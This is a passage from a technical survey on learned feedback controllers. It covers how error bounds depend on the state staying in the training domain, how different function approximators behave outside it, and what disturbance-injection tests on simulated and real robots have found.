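Reducing α makes the policy less sensitive to measurement errors but may prevent it from matching the expert. In a simulation of a vehicle with four states, the expert was an LQR controller with slope 0.51. A policy with α = 1 reproduced it exactly. A policy with α = 0.1 could not, and it tracked the reference path less well when the measurements were exact. With measurement errors of up to 0.5, its performance hardly changed, while the other two controllers performed worse. Errors of that size can change the LQR controller's control input by about 0.26, but that of the policy with α = 0.1 by only 0.05.

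### Where the error bounds presuppose a domain

All these results need a bound on the error at every state the loop can reach, not just at the training samples, as Fabiani points out in *Generalization as a robust performance property of learning-enabled dynamical systems* (2026).

Fabiani's main theorem bounds how far apart two trajectories end when their controllers were trained on datasets of N samples that differ in a single sample. It treats the difference between the controllers as a disturbance. If that difference is at most ζ_N, the trajectories end at most Gζ_N apart, where the gain G depends on how strongly the loop damps disturbances. For several common learning methods, ζ_N shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The theorem assumes that the bound ζ_N holds for every possible input to the controller, but Fabiani notes that a bound that holds only on a set is enough if the trajectories stay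 in that set.

A controller can be inaccurate even when ζ_N is small. In Fabiani's example, a kernel method learns a correction, −0.6 tanh(x₁ − x₂), that an expert adds to a linear controller. The training states come from the square where both coordinates lie between −2 and 2. As the number of samples, N, rose from 25 to 1,000, the effect of replacing one sample fell roughly as 1/N, both in the controller and in the final state. But the method uses Gaussian functions centered on the samples, which fade to zero far from the data. Two learned controllers will agree closely far outside the square because both apply almost no correction there, even though the expert's correction can be close to 0.6 in size.

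Olkin, Compton and Ames (2026), in *Stability of Control Lyapunov Function Guided Reinforcement Learning*, treat the error of a reinforcement learning policy in the same way. The designer chooses a control Lyapunov function in advance and rewards the learner for keeping it low and reducing it at a set rate. Olkin and colleagues prove that, near the target, the value function J of the exact optimal policy shrinks by a constant factor at each step. For a learned policy that differs from the optimum by a bounded amount, they obtain

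J(next) ≤ qJ(x) + σ(‖d‖)

where d is the resulting disturbance, and they conclude that the loop is input-to-state stable.

The function σ in this proof comes from a bound over a compact sublevel set, but the proof does not show that the disturbed state stays in that set. The result also places no upper limit on the disturbance, so it would cover one large enough to push the state out of the set in one step. The missing condition, derived above, is that the largest disturbance must satisfy σ(‖d‖) ≤ (1 − q)r, where r is the height of a sublevel set of J on which σ is valid.

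In a simulation of a double integrator, a mass that a force moves along a line, a trained policy kept the system within the theoretical bound from all 2,000 sampled starting states. This suggests that the learning error was small enough in that two-state problem, but it does not establish the missing condition for other systems.

### The circular assumption and its repair

The gap is a circular argument. The error bound holds if the state stays in the set, and the state stays in the set if the error bound holds. Both statements can be true while the state leaves the set and the error grows past the bound, because both are conditional and neither condition is met.

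The argument becomes valid if the engineer chooses the set S first and checks the disturbance condition at every state in it. If the state xₖ is in S, the error bound applies there, so V is at most r at the next step and xₖ₊₁ is also in S. By induction, every trajectory that starts in S stays in S. In continuous time, it is enough that V decreases on the surface where V = r. Al Makdah and colleagues' condition serves the same purpose for a ball, since it limits the total error before any trajectory begins.

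This repair is harder to apply when a controller learns during operation, because the engineer needs the state to stay in a set before there is a fitted controller to check. Jiang and Jiang (2013), in *Robust Adaptive Dynamic Programming for Optimal Nonlinear Control Design*, address this problem for systems with unknown dynamics and a part whose state the controller cannot measure. Their proof that the learned functions converge assumes that the measured state always stays in the compact set Ω on which they fit the functions.

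To justify this assumption, Jiang and Jiang start with a known policy that keeps the whole system input-to-state stable when they add exploration noise to its input. Bounded noise then cannot drive the state arbitrarily far, so they can choose a compact invariant set before learning begins and take Ω from it. Because the initial policy controls the system while they collect data, the state stays in Ω however poor the early fits are.

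After learning, they check the new policy on a smaller set, where the value function V of the last iteration's policy is at most d. At every state in this set except the target, the combined error e(x) must satisfy |e(x)| < g(‖x‖), where g is a tolerance that shrinks to zero at the target. A second condition limits how strongly the unmeasured part can act on the measured part.

Their proof then considers an artificial system whose error equals the real error inside the set and is zero outside it. This system converges from every starting state. They also construct an estimate of the region of attraction that trajectories of the artificial system never leave and on which V is at most d. The artificial and real systems are identical on that region, so the real system also converges from there, regardless of how the fitted policy behaves outside it. Their algorithm switches to the learned policy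 only when the state is in this region.

Jiang and Jiang also multiply the learned input by 1 + (R/2)m², where R is the weight on control effort and m is a positive factor chosen by the designer, which may grow with distance from the target. The tolerance g increases in proportion to m, but the multiplication also amplifies the fitting error, whose contribution grows with m². The permitted fitting error therefore shrinks roughly as 1/m when m is large, so a designer who wants more robustness against the unmeasured part needs a more accurate fit.

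The test system was a simulated arm that moves at the elbow, with the neural signal to the muscle left unmeasured. The initial policy was linear, and the invariant set included angles up to 0.8 radians from the target and speeds up to 3.5 radians per second. The arm started 0.785 radians from the target, and learning converged after ten iterations.

The method must start with a robustly stabilizing policy, which may be hard to find for an unstable system with unknown dynamics. Its guarantee covers the unmeasured part only within the assumed limits. A separate gust could still push the arm out of the region where the learned policy is valid, so the engineer would need to reserve part of the margin for gusts.

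## What a controller does outside its training domain

When a disturbance pushes the state out of the training domain, the controller keeps computing inputs from the same formula. Deptula, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Approximate Dynamic Programming*, note that common approximators tend either to grow or to decay there, depending on the functions the designer chose. A growing input may bring the state back or drive it farther away, while a decaying input leaves the system to move as it would without control.

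### How each approximator extrapolates

Approximators are easiest to compare along a ray x = tv, where v is a fixed direction and t is the distance from the target. Far out, a polynomial of degree n behaves like its highest-degree terms alone:

û(tv) ≈ pₙ(v)tⁿ

where pₙ(v) is the value of those terms at v. If n is even, the input is the same on opposite sides of the target, so in a one-state system it pushes outward on one side. If n is odd, the input changes sign with the state, and it can be right on both sides, like controller A in the one-state example, or wrong on both, like controller B. Least-squares fitting chooses the leading coefficients to reduce the error inside the domain, whatever their effect on the sign outside.

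A radial basis function network is a sum of bumps centered on chosen states cᵢ:

û(x) = Σ wᵢ exp(−‖x − cᵢ‖²/(2λ²))

The length scale λ sets the width of the bumps. Each bump falls to about 0.03 percent of its height at a distance of 4λ from its center. The restoring input is therefore almost zero beyond a few length scales from the outermost center.

A Gaussian process, which also estimates its own uncertainty, has a mean prediction of a similar form:

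û(x) = m(x) + Σ hᵢ k(x, xᵢ)

Here the xᵢ are the training states, the weights hᵢ are fixed after training, and m is the prior mean, which the designer chooses before seeing data. With the common squared-exponential kernel k, each term in the sum is a bump like those above, so only m(x) remains far from the data. *Physics-informed Gaussian Processes as Linear Model Predictive Controller* (2024) proves this return to the prior for a controller that is a function of time and has a single data point. Designers often set m to zero, which leaves no restoring input far from the data. If they set m to the LQR controller instead, the system falls back on LQR there.

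A network with tanh or sigmoid activations levels off. For networks with one input and a training interval from a to b, Dakhmouche and Gorji (2025), in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?*, prove that

|û(x) − c₊| ≤ C exp(−κ(x − b))

as x grows, with a similar bound on the other side. The plateau c₊ and the constants C and κ depend on the weights. With several states, the same happens along each ray, because every unit in the first layer either saturates or stays constant, but different rays can have different plateaus.

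The plateau can be far from the value at the edge of the domain. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, fitted a sigmoid network to x² between −3 and 3, where x² is 9 at both edges. Outside that range, the network's output leveled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. A controller that uses such a network can apply a constant input well above or below the one it applied at the edge.

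Networks with ReLU activations, which return zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, are piecewise linear, so they must become linear eventually. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, show that this happens soon after leaving the data. For a very wide two-layer network trained by gradient descent, they prove that

û(x + hv) − û(x) → β_v h

as x moves out along the ray in direction v. The slope β_v depends on the training data and the direction, and the error in the slope shrinks in proportion to 1/t. In experiments with networks of various depths and widths, straight lines fitted to the predictions outside the data had R² above 0.99. Kim (2025), in *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel*, finds quadratic behavior instead for test points close to the origin, but in control the origin is the target and normally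 lies inside the domain.

A linear restoring input is appropriate for a linear system. Xu and colleagues prove that a ReLU network learns a linear function everywhere, given enough training data covering all directions. When they restricted some coordinates of the training data to one sign or a fixed value, errors outside that data were much larger. A drone controller trained only on states above the target altitude could therefore extrapolate badly below it.

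Directions missing from the training data matter even for a linear controller u = Kx. *Implicit Bias of Policy Gradient in Linear Quadratic Control* (2024) considers training by gradient descent on the cost, starting from K = 0. The rows of every update to K are linear combinations of states visited during training, so Kv stays zero for any direction v perpendicular to all of those states. The controller does not respond to a disturbance along v, which is dangerous if the plant is unstable in that direction.

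Smooth relatives of ReLU extrapolate in much the same way. A single GELU unit grows in one direction and approaches zero in the other, but a network usually contains units that grow in each direction. Rocha and colleagues trained 15 GELU networks on x², and the outputs of 14 grew without bound in both directions.

*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) reports that the predictions of some large networks often drift instead toward a constant close to the best guess a network could make without seeing its input. For a controller trained on squared error, that guess is the average control action in the training data. Rocha and colleagues attribute the drift to high-dimensional inputs, normalization layers and bounded outputs. They expect outputs to grow in low-dimensional regression networks without these features, and many small controllers are networks of this type.

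An engineer cannot tell from accuracy inside the domain which of these behaviors to expect. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) fits three networks to two years of soil settlement, all with training errors of 2 to 3 millimeters. When the predictions were extended to ten years, the ReLU network had an error of 104 millimeters, while the tanh and sigmoid networks leveled off too early and had errors of 32 millimeters.

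### Fitted controllers and fitted value functions

Many methods fit the value function and compute the input from its slope, as

û(x) = −½R⁻¹g(x)ᵀ∇V̂(x)

When a controller computes its input from the slope of a fitted value function, the input extrapolates differently from the fit itself. For the system dx/dt = u with cost x² + u², the value function is x², which Rocha and colleagues fitted, and the optimal input is minus half its slope, or −x. Their ReLU fit continues beyond x = 3 with a slope of about 6, so at x = 6 it gives an input of about −3, where the optimum is −6. The sigmoid fit levels off, so its input fades to zero. A GELU fit has slopes of 5.50 far to the right and −5.93 far to the left, which give nearly constant inputs of −2.75 and 2.97.

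Approximating the value function with radial basis functions can reverse the sign of the control input outside the domain. If V̂ is positive at the edge of the domain, as a value function must be, and decays to zero far away, it must slope downward somewhere beyond the edge. There, moving away from the target reduces V̂, so in this one-state system the formula pushes the state outward. A controller fitted directly with the same basis functions could decay to zero without changing sign.

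The table assumes that g is constant and that the Gaussian process has a squared-exponential kernel.

| Approximator | Input far out, from a fitted controller | Input far out, from a fitted value function |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree n | Grows like tⁿ, with either sign | Grows like tⁿ⁻¹, with either sign |
| ReLU network | Linear along each ray | Constant along each ray |
| Tanh or sigmoid network | Constant along each ray | Fades to zero |
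| Radial basis functions | Fades to zero | Can reverse, then fades to zero |
| Gaussian process | Returns to the prior controller | Returns to the input from the prior value function |

A controller can be accurate while its value function is inaccurate, even inside the training domain. In *Optimal feedback control of dynamical systems via value-function approximation* (2023), the network trained only to minimize the control cost gave a very good approximation of the optimal input but the worst approximation of V and its derivative. This can happen because û depends on V̂ only through gᵀ∇V̂, so the training objective does not constrain the height of V̂ or the other components of its gradient. Good control performance is therefore not enough to justify using such a V̂ as a Lyapunov function.

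Training can also hide the problem by excluding trajectories that leave the domain. In *Learning Optimal Feedback Operators and their Polynomial Approximation*, Kunisch, Vásquez-Varas and Walter (2022) fit a polynomial value function on a box and assign infinite cost to any candidate whose training trajectories leave it. Their theory assumes that the optimal trajectories stay at least a fixed distance inside the box. The infinite cost favors controllers that keep undisturbed trajectories in the box, but a gust can still push the state out.

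Expert demonstrations do not determine the correct value function at states the expert never visited. Luo, Xu and Ma (2019), in *Learning Self-Correctable Policies and Value Functions from Demonstrations with Negative Sampling*, point out that changing what the expert would do at those states does not affect its performance, so many value functions fit the data equally well. Whether a policy returns to the demonstrated states depends on how the fitted value function happens to slope around them.

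### Fitted models of the dynamics

An engineer who does not know the dynamics may fit a model and derive the controller from it. The model extrapolates by the same rules. In the one-state example, suppose a ReLU network learns the plant term x³ exactly on the training domain and continues as 3x − 2 beyond x = 1. A controller that cancels the modeled term and adds −x then gives

dx/dt = x³ − (3x − 2) − x

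This controller brings the state back from 1.6, but the state diverges from starting points beyond about 1.68, where the neglected growth of x³ is too large. A model whose output fell to zero outside the training domain would underestimate the plant even more.

Beckers and Hirche (2018), in *Stability of Gaussian Process State Space Models*, show that a model that predicts the next state directly can produce bounded trajectories even when the real system diverges. With a squared-exponential kernel and a zero prior mean, the predicted next state goes to zero as the current state moves away from the data, so every trajectory of the model is bounded. They trained such a model on a Van der Pol oscillator, using 441 points from the square where both coordinates lie between −4 and 4. From a starting state inside that square, (2.2, 0), the real trajectory diverged while the predicted one stayed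 bounded. A planner that relied on the model might treat control as unnecessary.

The same models can contain equilibria that the real system does not have. Beckers and Hirche generated 100 random linear systems with two states and trained a model of each on the square from −1 to 1. A linear system normally has one equilibrium, but 49 of the squared-exponential models had three. This is probably because half of all systems drawn this way are unstable. Near the target, the model of an unstable system predicts growth away from it, but farther out its predictions must fall back to zero, so on each side there is a state that it predicts will not change.

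*Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) describes how a network trained offline changes the distribution of states it must cover once its outputs act on the system. In tests on a Duffing oscillator, a standard nonlinear spring system, fixed networks failed, while networks that kept learning within bounds limited the divergence.

### Return, false equilibria, oscillation and divergence

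After the state leaves the domain, the closed loop may bring it back, hold it at a false equilibrium, make it oscillate, or let it diverge. In a one-state system the outcome depends on whether the restoring input outweighs the plant's outward push. Suppose that, far out on the positive side, the plant pushes outward at a rate axᵖ and the controller pushes inward at a rate bx^q, with a and b positive. Then

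- the state returns if q > p, or if q = p and b > a;
- if q < p, it returns only from below x = (b/a)^(1/(p − q)) and diverges from above.

If p is greater than 1, divergence takes the form of the finite escape seen earlier.

In the one-state example the plant term is x³, so p = 3. Suppose each approximator matches the optimal controller exactly up to x = 1. If the input stays constant beyond that edge, the boundary is 1.34, as found earlier. If the input fades from its edge value, the boundary is between 1 and 1.34. A ReLU network that continues the optimal controller's slope at the edge, about −5.83, returns the state from anywhere below 2.04. It fails at larger states because a linear input cannot match cubic growth.

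The plant's stability can matter more than the approximator. For dx/dt = x + u with cost x² + u², the optimal input is −2.414x. A ReLU value function fitted up to x = 3 gives a constant input of about −7.24 beyond that point, so the state diverges if it starts above 7.24. For the stable plant dx/dt = −x + u, the same kind of fit returns the state to the fitted range from any starting point, as would zero input.

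A stable plant can still settle in the wrong place. If an invalid controller applies a constant outward input of 5 in the stable example, the state comes to rest at x = 5, a false equilibrium where the plant's pull and the controller's push cancel. A more realistic case comes from experiments by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues, in which an aircraft settled into steady flight away from its target.

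Oscillation needs at least two state variables or a controller that acts in discrete steps. For example, a controller for the system xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + uₖ might apply uₖ = −xₖ inside its training domain from −1 to 1, which brings the state to zero in one step. If its output levels off at −4 well before x = 2, and at +4 well before x = −2, a state at 2 jumps to −2, then back to 2, and keeps alternating forever. In discrete time, an input that is too strong can therefore be as harmful as one that is too weak.

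With several states, distance alone may not show whether the system is returning, because a trajectory can move away before it comes back. An engineer can use a function W that grows with distance and check that

∇W(x)ᵀf(x) + ∇W(x)ᵀg(x)û(x) < 0

outside the domain. The first term is the plant's effect on W and the second is the controller's. If the inequality holds with some margin, W must keep falling until the state re-enters a sublevel set of W that covers the domain. At states where ∇Wᵀg is zero, the controller cannot change W, so the plant term must be negative by itself. Failing this test does not prove divergence, since another choice of W might pass.

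Stein (2003), in the published version of a 1989 lecture, calls controllers for unstable systems "operationally critical". One example is a stick balanced on a hand. Its tilt grows exponentially at a rate √(g/L), where g is gravitational acceleration and L is the stick's length. If an invalid controller applies no useful input for half a second, the tilt of a one-meter stick grows about fivefold, and that of a 25-centimeter stick about 23-fold. A hanging pendulum is stable and would only swing during that time.

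A controller that pushes the wrong way with growing force can destabilize a system that is stable without control. Simchowitz and colleagues built linear systems that were stable with zero input but became unstable when the controller imitated the expert. A stable system tolerates inputs that fade or level off much better than inputs that grow.

### When no controller could have recovered

A system may also fail to return because its motors are too weak. For example, in the system dx/dt = x + u with |u| ≤ 1, when x > 1, even full inward input leaves dx/dt positive, so no controller can bring the state back. This is a loss of control authority, and a better approximation would not help.

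For a linear system dx/dt = Ax + Bu with several states, the same argument works for each unstable mode. Let λ be a positive real eigenvalue of A, and let q satisfy qᵀA = λqᵀ. The number z = qᵀx then obeys

dz/dt = λz + qᵀBu

If |qᵀBu| is at most b for every allowed input, then |z| grows without bound once it exceeds b/λ. A faster instability therefore narrows the range of recoverable states.

This limit rules out global guarantees. *Saturated feedback stabilizability to trajectories for the Schlögl parabolic equation* (2021) proves that a bounded control cannot make the paper's system converge exponentially from every state if the uncontrolled dynamics are unstable. Stein lists it as a basic fact that closed loops with unstable components are only locally stable. *Local stabilization of an unstable parabolic equation via saturated controls* (2019) states that a disturbance makes the region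 of attraction much harder to estimate, because the region's size has to be weighed against the largest disturbance.

The null-controllable region is the set of states that some allowed control can bring to the target. A particular controller's region of attraction lies inside it and may be much smaller. Hu and Lin (2001), in *Practical Stabilization on Null Controllable Region*, describe feedback laws for linear systems with limited inputs whose region of attraction in some cases covers the whole null-controllable region. Heim and Spröwitz (2018), in *Beyond Basins of Attraction*, draw a related distinction for simple models of running. They compute sets that are valid for all robust controllers, so a designer can measure how much robustness the machine allows before choosing a controller.

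Luo and colleagues explicitly assume recoverability, meaning that near every demonstrated state, some input close to the expert's brings the system closer to the demonstrated states. They note that the assumption fails, for example, for a robot that has fallen off a cliff.

An engineer can investigate which kind of failure occurred by searching for an input sequence, within the limits, that leads from the recorded state at the end of the disturbance back to the target. If the search finds one and it works on the real dynamics, the controller was at fault. If it finds none, the search itself may have failed, so the engineer needs a proof, such as the bound b/λ, before attributing the failure to the motors. Checking the recorded inputs is quicker but gives weaker evidence. An input well below its limit or in the wrong direction suggests that the approximation was at fault, but an input at its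 limit is inconclusive because the controller may have reacted too late.

The timing of the engineer's test matters, as the one-state example shows. Suppose the input limit is 5, which is enough to counter the plant term x³ up to x = 1.71. A kick leaves the state at 1.6, where controller B applies −2.35. An input of −5 would bring the state back, so the approximation is at fault. But under B the state passes 1.71 after about 0.03 time units, and from then on no controller can bring it back. An engineer who tested only a later state would wrongly blame a lack of control authority.

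### Why a brief disturbance can have a permanent effect

After a gust ends, whether the system recovers depends only on the state the gust left it in. If that state is outside the controller's region of attraction, the system never returns to the target under that controller, even if the air stays calm.

Because of this boundary, a small change in a disturbance can determine whether the system recovers. If a constant push of 3 acts on the one-state system under controller B, starting from rest, the state crosses the edge of B's region of attraction, at 1.53, after about 0.79 time units. The state returns to zero if the push stops at 0.75 time units, but grows without bound if it stops at 0.85.

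A gust can have a lasting effect without making an aircraft diverge. It can move the aircraft from the region of attraction of its intended course to that of a false equilibrium, where it flies steadily at the wrong altitude. Waiting does not return it to its course, and neither does restarting the same controller, unless the restart clears an internal memory. Recovery requires either a second disturbance that happens to push the aircraft back or a different controller that is valid at the current state, provided the motors are still strong enough to bring it back.

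The closed-loop Jacobian test cannot measure this risk. *Constrained basin stability for studying transient phenomena in dynamical systems* (2016) discusses measures that cover large deviations. Basin stability depends on where trajectories end up after a perturbation. Survivability is the fraction of trajectories that stay within a desirable region for a given time. A drone that dips into the ground and then returns to its hover point does well on basin stability but fails on survivability, so the paper combines the two measures.

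## What tests with injected disturbances have found

Engineers can look for the edge of a controller's stable region by injecting larger and larger disturbances into the running system until the controller fails to recover. Researchers usually report the size of the disturbance, but rarely report whether it drove the state out of the training domain.

### Learned feedback against precomputed inputs

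In *Feedback Solution to Optimal Switching Problems with Switching Cost*, Heydari (2014) simulated two tanks. A valve fills the upper tank, which leaks into the lower one. The learned controller sets the valve to closed, half open or fully open to hold the lower tank's level at 0.5. Heydari trained it without disturbances on upper levels from 0 to 1 and lower levels from 0 to 0.8. During operation, a random disturbance between 0 and 0.005 acted on both levels. The controller still tracked the target with a small steady error, but a valve sequence computed in advance for undisturbed tanks failed, which Heydari describes as instability.

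The levels cannot grow without limit in this model, because each tank leaks faster as it fills. If the disturbance acts at every control step, it adds an average of a tenth of the valve's full flow to each tank. With this extra flow, a fixed valve schedule that would otherwise hold the lower level at 0.5 lets it rise toward about 0.82, slightly past the edge of the training domain. The feedback controller kept the lower level well inside the domain. Heydari does not show the upper level for this run.

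Heydari's *Optimal Triggering of Networked Control Systems* (2014) provides a second test, using the plant dx/dt = sin x + u and the known control law u = −sin x − x. The learned part decides when a sensor should send a new measurement over a network, and the controller holds its last input between messages. Heydari trained this part with the current state and the last transmitted state both between −2 and 2. From x = 1, under a random force between 0 and 0.01, five messages in 300 steps were enough to control the state, while an input computed in advance let it drift away. Another version, which used a rough model of the plant between messages, still worked when the network lost 90 percent of the messages.

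Feedback helps because it changes how a deviation from the planned trajectory develops. For a small deviation e and an input computed in advance,

de/dt ≈ (∂f/∂x)e + w

With continuous feedback, the closed-loop Jacobian, which also contains the controller's slope, takes the place of ∂f/∂x.

In Heydari's second plant, the coefficient of e near the target is +1 without feedback and −1 with continuous feedback. Without feedback, an average force of 0.005 produces a deviation that grows to roughly 1.5 over the six-second run, whereas continuous feedback keeps the state less than 0.01 from the target under the same force.

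The improvement depends entirely on the controller's slope at the states the system visits. Outside the training domain, nothing limits the error in that slope, so feedback may shrink the deviation or amplify it. Heydari's switching paper therefore limits its claim to trajectories that stay in the domain. For learning during operation, the networked-control paper suggests monitoring the state and switching to a known stabilizing policy near the domain's boundary. The two simulations do not test what happens outside the domain, because their disturbances are too small to move the state far while the feedback is working.

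### The 2022 cart-pole benchmark

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) made a much broader comparison on a simulated cart that balances a pole in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*. They trained controllers with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are general-purpose methods. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the controller against a second learner that applies destabilizing forces, and a variant called RAP uses a population of such opponents. Training included no disturbances other than the forces these opponents applied.

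Glossop and colleagues added disturbances to the measurements, to the motor force, or as a force on the top of the pole. Each disturbance was white noise, a lasting step, a short impulse, a sawtooth wave or a triangle wave. They raised the disturbance level until every controller failed.

The two methods designed for robustness did about as well as the two that were not. PPO was often the best of the four, with almost ideal performance under a constant motor-force error of up to 5 newtons. All four performed better under motor-force errors than under forces on the pole or measurement errors.

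Glossop and colleagues expected a short impulse to reduce performance less than a lasting step, but impulses in the motor force or on the pole reduced it just as dramatically. A bounded region of attraction would produce this result. An impulse of the same length in the measurements had little effect, even at very high values.

PPO and RAP controllers trained without white noise almost always did best, even in noisy tests. Training with noise helped only under heavy noise in the forces on the pole. That gain was small, and training PPO for twice as long did not increase it.

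The scoring limits what these results show about stability. Glossop and colleagues averaged the reward over the length of each run, so a run that ended early was not penalized for the missing steps. They report rewards but not the states reached, so readers cannot tell which failures began outside the training domain.

Newer benchmarks cover more systems and more kinds of disturbance. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) applies five kinds after training, across 102 simulated tasks: measurement noise, action noise, sudden changes in velocity, a shift in gravity and a sustained force. *MSK-Bench* (2026) tests controllers for a simulated muscle-driven human body under action noise, measurement noise and altered dynamics. It reports success in the training environment separately because that environment already contains noise, so it does not serve as a test with zero disturbance.

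Robot controllers with similar success rates in undisturbed tests can perform very differently when disturbed. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) compares four learning methods on four manipulation tasks with real robots, first with objects starting where they did in training and then with people disturbing them. When the task was closing a trash bin, the undisturbed success rates were 0.93, 0.93, 1 and 1. With disturbances they fell to 0.07, 0.33, 0.47 and 0.93. All the rates are close to multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests 15 trials each. Small differences therefore mean little, but the gap between 0.07 and 0.93 is too large to be chance. The success rates do not measure how far the disturbances took the objects from the training data.

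### Pushes larger than those in training

Mandralis, Murray and Gharib (2025), in *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition*, studied a quadrotor that tilts its rotors in midair to land on its wheels. They trained a controller by reinforcement learning in simulation, with one random push per episode. The push was at most a fifth of one rotor's maximum thrust and lasted up to 0.2 seconds. An episode ended early if the aircraft exceeded 2 meters per second or was more than 1.5 meters horizontally from the goal. They then simulated 64 pushes in different horizontal directions, with forces between 0.6 and 8 times one rotor's maximum thrust.

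The learned controller landed gently and close to the goal for pushes of up to five or six rotor thrusts, 25 to 30 times the training limit, but failed for larger ones. A model predictive controller landed less precisely and often too fast, but it recovered from some pushes that were too large for the learned controller.

These results do not show how well the learned controller extrapolates, because the effect of a push also depends on how long it lasts. The four rotors together can lift twice the aircraft's weight, so a push equal to the thrust of five rotors accelerates it at about 25 meters per second squared. Starting from rest, the aircraft would pass the training limit of 2 meters per second after about 0.08 seconds. Mandralis and colleagues do not report how long the test pushes lasted or what speeds the aircraft reached, so it is unclear whether the state left the training domain.

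Another test used an uneven fault, with three rotors weakened by 10 to 20 percent and the fourth strengthened by 10 percent. The learned controller had been trained only with all the rotors varied together, but it still recovered from considerable pushes. The predictive controller, which had no information about the fault, failed in almost every test.

*Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (Banuş, Saranlı and Ankaralı, 2026) shows in more detail where failures begin. On a simulated four-legged robot, a learned policy adjusts quantities such as foot placement and step timing, and a model-based controller turns these into joint commands. Training included sudden changes in body velocity of up to 3 meters per second. The tests used changes of 0.5 to 5 meters per second in six directions, with 100 runs of each policy for every combination of size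 and direction.

Three separately trained policies survived 77 percent of the runs on average, compared with 50 percent for a purely model-based controller. Policies that command the joints directly survived 54 percent, but they were trained with a standard recipe not tailored to these disturbances, so this comparison does not show which design is better.

The new policies often recovered from kicks well above the training limit. They survived every run with kicks of up to 2 meters per second. Half their runs failed at 4.19 meters per second for kicks to the left and 3.80 for kicks to the right, compared with 2.26 and 1.96 for the model-based controller. With backward kicks of 5 meters per second, they still survived 70 percent of runs.

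A kick of 5 meters per second changes the robot's velocity more than any single training kick could, so some tests probably began outside the training domain. However, training kicks could come every 1.6 seconds and might have added up, and Banuş and colleagues do not report the range of velocities reached in training. They count the robot as surviving a run if it does not fall or tilt too far within 5.5 seconds, even if it does not return to the commanded motion.

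*Learning Natural and Robust Hexapod Locomotion over Complex Terrains via Motion Priors* (2025) also finds thresholds in simulations of a six-legged robot on flat ground. Learned and predictive controllers regained stability after velocity disturbances up to a limit and lost control beyond it. The new learned controller tolerated the largest disturbances. The robot was least tolerant along one horizontal axis, so testing only the other would have overstated its robustness.

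### Disturbances of an unfamiliar kind

A disturbance doesn't have to be large to invalidate a fit. In *Neural-ESO*, Zhang, Suganda and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the ground effect, the disturbance a quadrotor experiences near the ground. They trained it on data from landings on flat ground, then flew a real quadrotor over flat ground, beside a slope, and in fast figure eights near the ground.

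The basic controller in these flights reacts to errors in position and velocity. Zhang and colleagues added either the network's prediction or an observer that estimates the disturbance from the measured motion, or both. The table gives the average altitude error in centimeters.

| Controller | Flat landing | Landing beside a slope | Fast flight near the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 10.95 | not reported | 4.08 |
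| Basic with network | 2.49 | 3.74 | 5.47 |
| Basic with observer | 1.84 | 0.66 | 1.91 |
| Basic with both | 0.37 | 1.53 | 4.09 |

The network greatly reduced the error in the conditions it had trained on, but it made the basic controller perform worse in fast flight. When the controller used both the network and the observer, the observer corrected part of the network's error. Another design, which replaces the observer with a network, became unstable in fast flight and could not finish the course.

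The network's inputs are position, velocity, thrust and attitude, and none of them describes the shape of the ground. A slope changes the relation between state and disturbance, so the network's prediction beside one can be wrong even at heights and speeds covered in training. Zhang and colleagues describe both new conditions as outside the training distribution but do not report how far the network's inputs went outside their training range.

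### Domain randomization and adversarial training

In domain randomization, the engineer varies the simulator at random during training. The changes may affect masses, motor strength, delays or external pushes. If ξ stands for everything that varies, training looks for a policy π that minimizes the average cost E[J(π, ξ)]. Adversarial training instead uses a second learner that chooses a disturbance d, within set limits, to make the cost as high as possible. The ideal result is the policy that solves

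min over π of max over d of J(π, d)

Both methods widen the training domain by moving the system to states that an undisturbed run would not reach, so the learner practices recovering from them. Varying the masses and motors also favors policies that work on a range of plants, so errors in the simulator's model matter less.

Varying the dynamics or applying disturbances during training makes a large difference in some cases. Mandralis and colleagues found that their policy did not work in another simulation or on the real aircraft unless they varied the motor response, thrust and tilting speed during training. *HAFO* (2025) describes a humanoid robot controller trained with adversarial upper-body motion and gradually increasing forces. In tests with constant and one-second forces from eight directions, the controller withstood larger forces in most directions than a version trained without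 the forces.

Zhou, Tan and Tzoumas (2026), in *Efficient Domain-Adaptive Policy Learning via Kernel Representation with Application to Quadrotor Control*, trained a policy on randomly generated disturbance functions and gave it an estimate of the current disturbance, updated during flight. In simulations with aerodynamic effects and various added forces, the policy's average position error was 3 to 4 centimeters, compared with 10 to 15 for two other learned controllers and 3 to 12 for two predictive controllers. With the estimate frozen, the error rose to about 40 centimeters, so varied training alone was not enough to keep the error low.

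The advantage was smaller on a real miniature quadrotor. In wind that varied between 1.5 and 2.5 meters per second, the tracking error was 8.8 centimeters, compared with 9.4 to 11.0 for the other controllers. Zhou and colleagues do not report whether the flights left the range of training states.

Neither form of training proves that the state will stay in the wider domain, because a controller can have a low average cost and still fail on rare occasions. If a crash has 1,000 times the cost of a normal run and happens once in 100,000 runs, it raises the average cost by only about 1 percent.

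Adversarial training is meant to prepare a controller for the worst case, but the adversary is also a learned policy and may not find the worst disturbance. It can only use the kinds of disturbance that the designer allows. In *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary applied forces, and the resulting policies also coped with errors in the system's mass, though better on some tasks than others.

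A controller trained on a wider domain can still fail outside it. Controller B in the one-state example recovers from a kick of 0.6 but not from one of 0.7, so training or testing with kicks of up to 0.6 would not reveal the failure. Stronger pushes during training also help little if the simulator ends episodes too early. For example, in the quadrotor experiment by Mandralis and colleagues, training beyond 2 meters per second would require a higher speed limit as well as stronger pushes.

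### What a disturbance test should report

A useful report gives the size, duration, direction and timing of each disturbance. A short push on a free body changes its velocity by the force times the duration divided by the mass, so the force alone doesn't determine the effect. Banuş and colleagues checked this by replacing their sudden velocity changes with 0.2-second forces of equal impulse, and the survival trends were similar.

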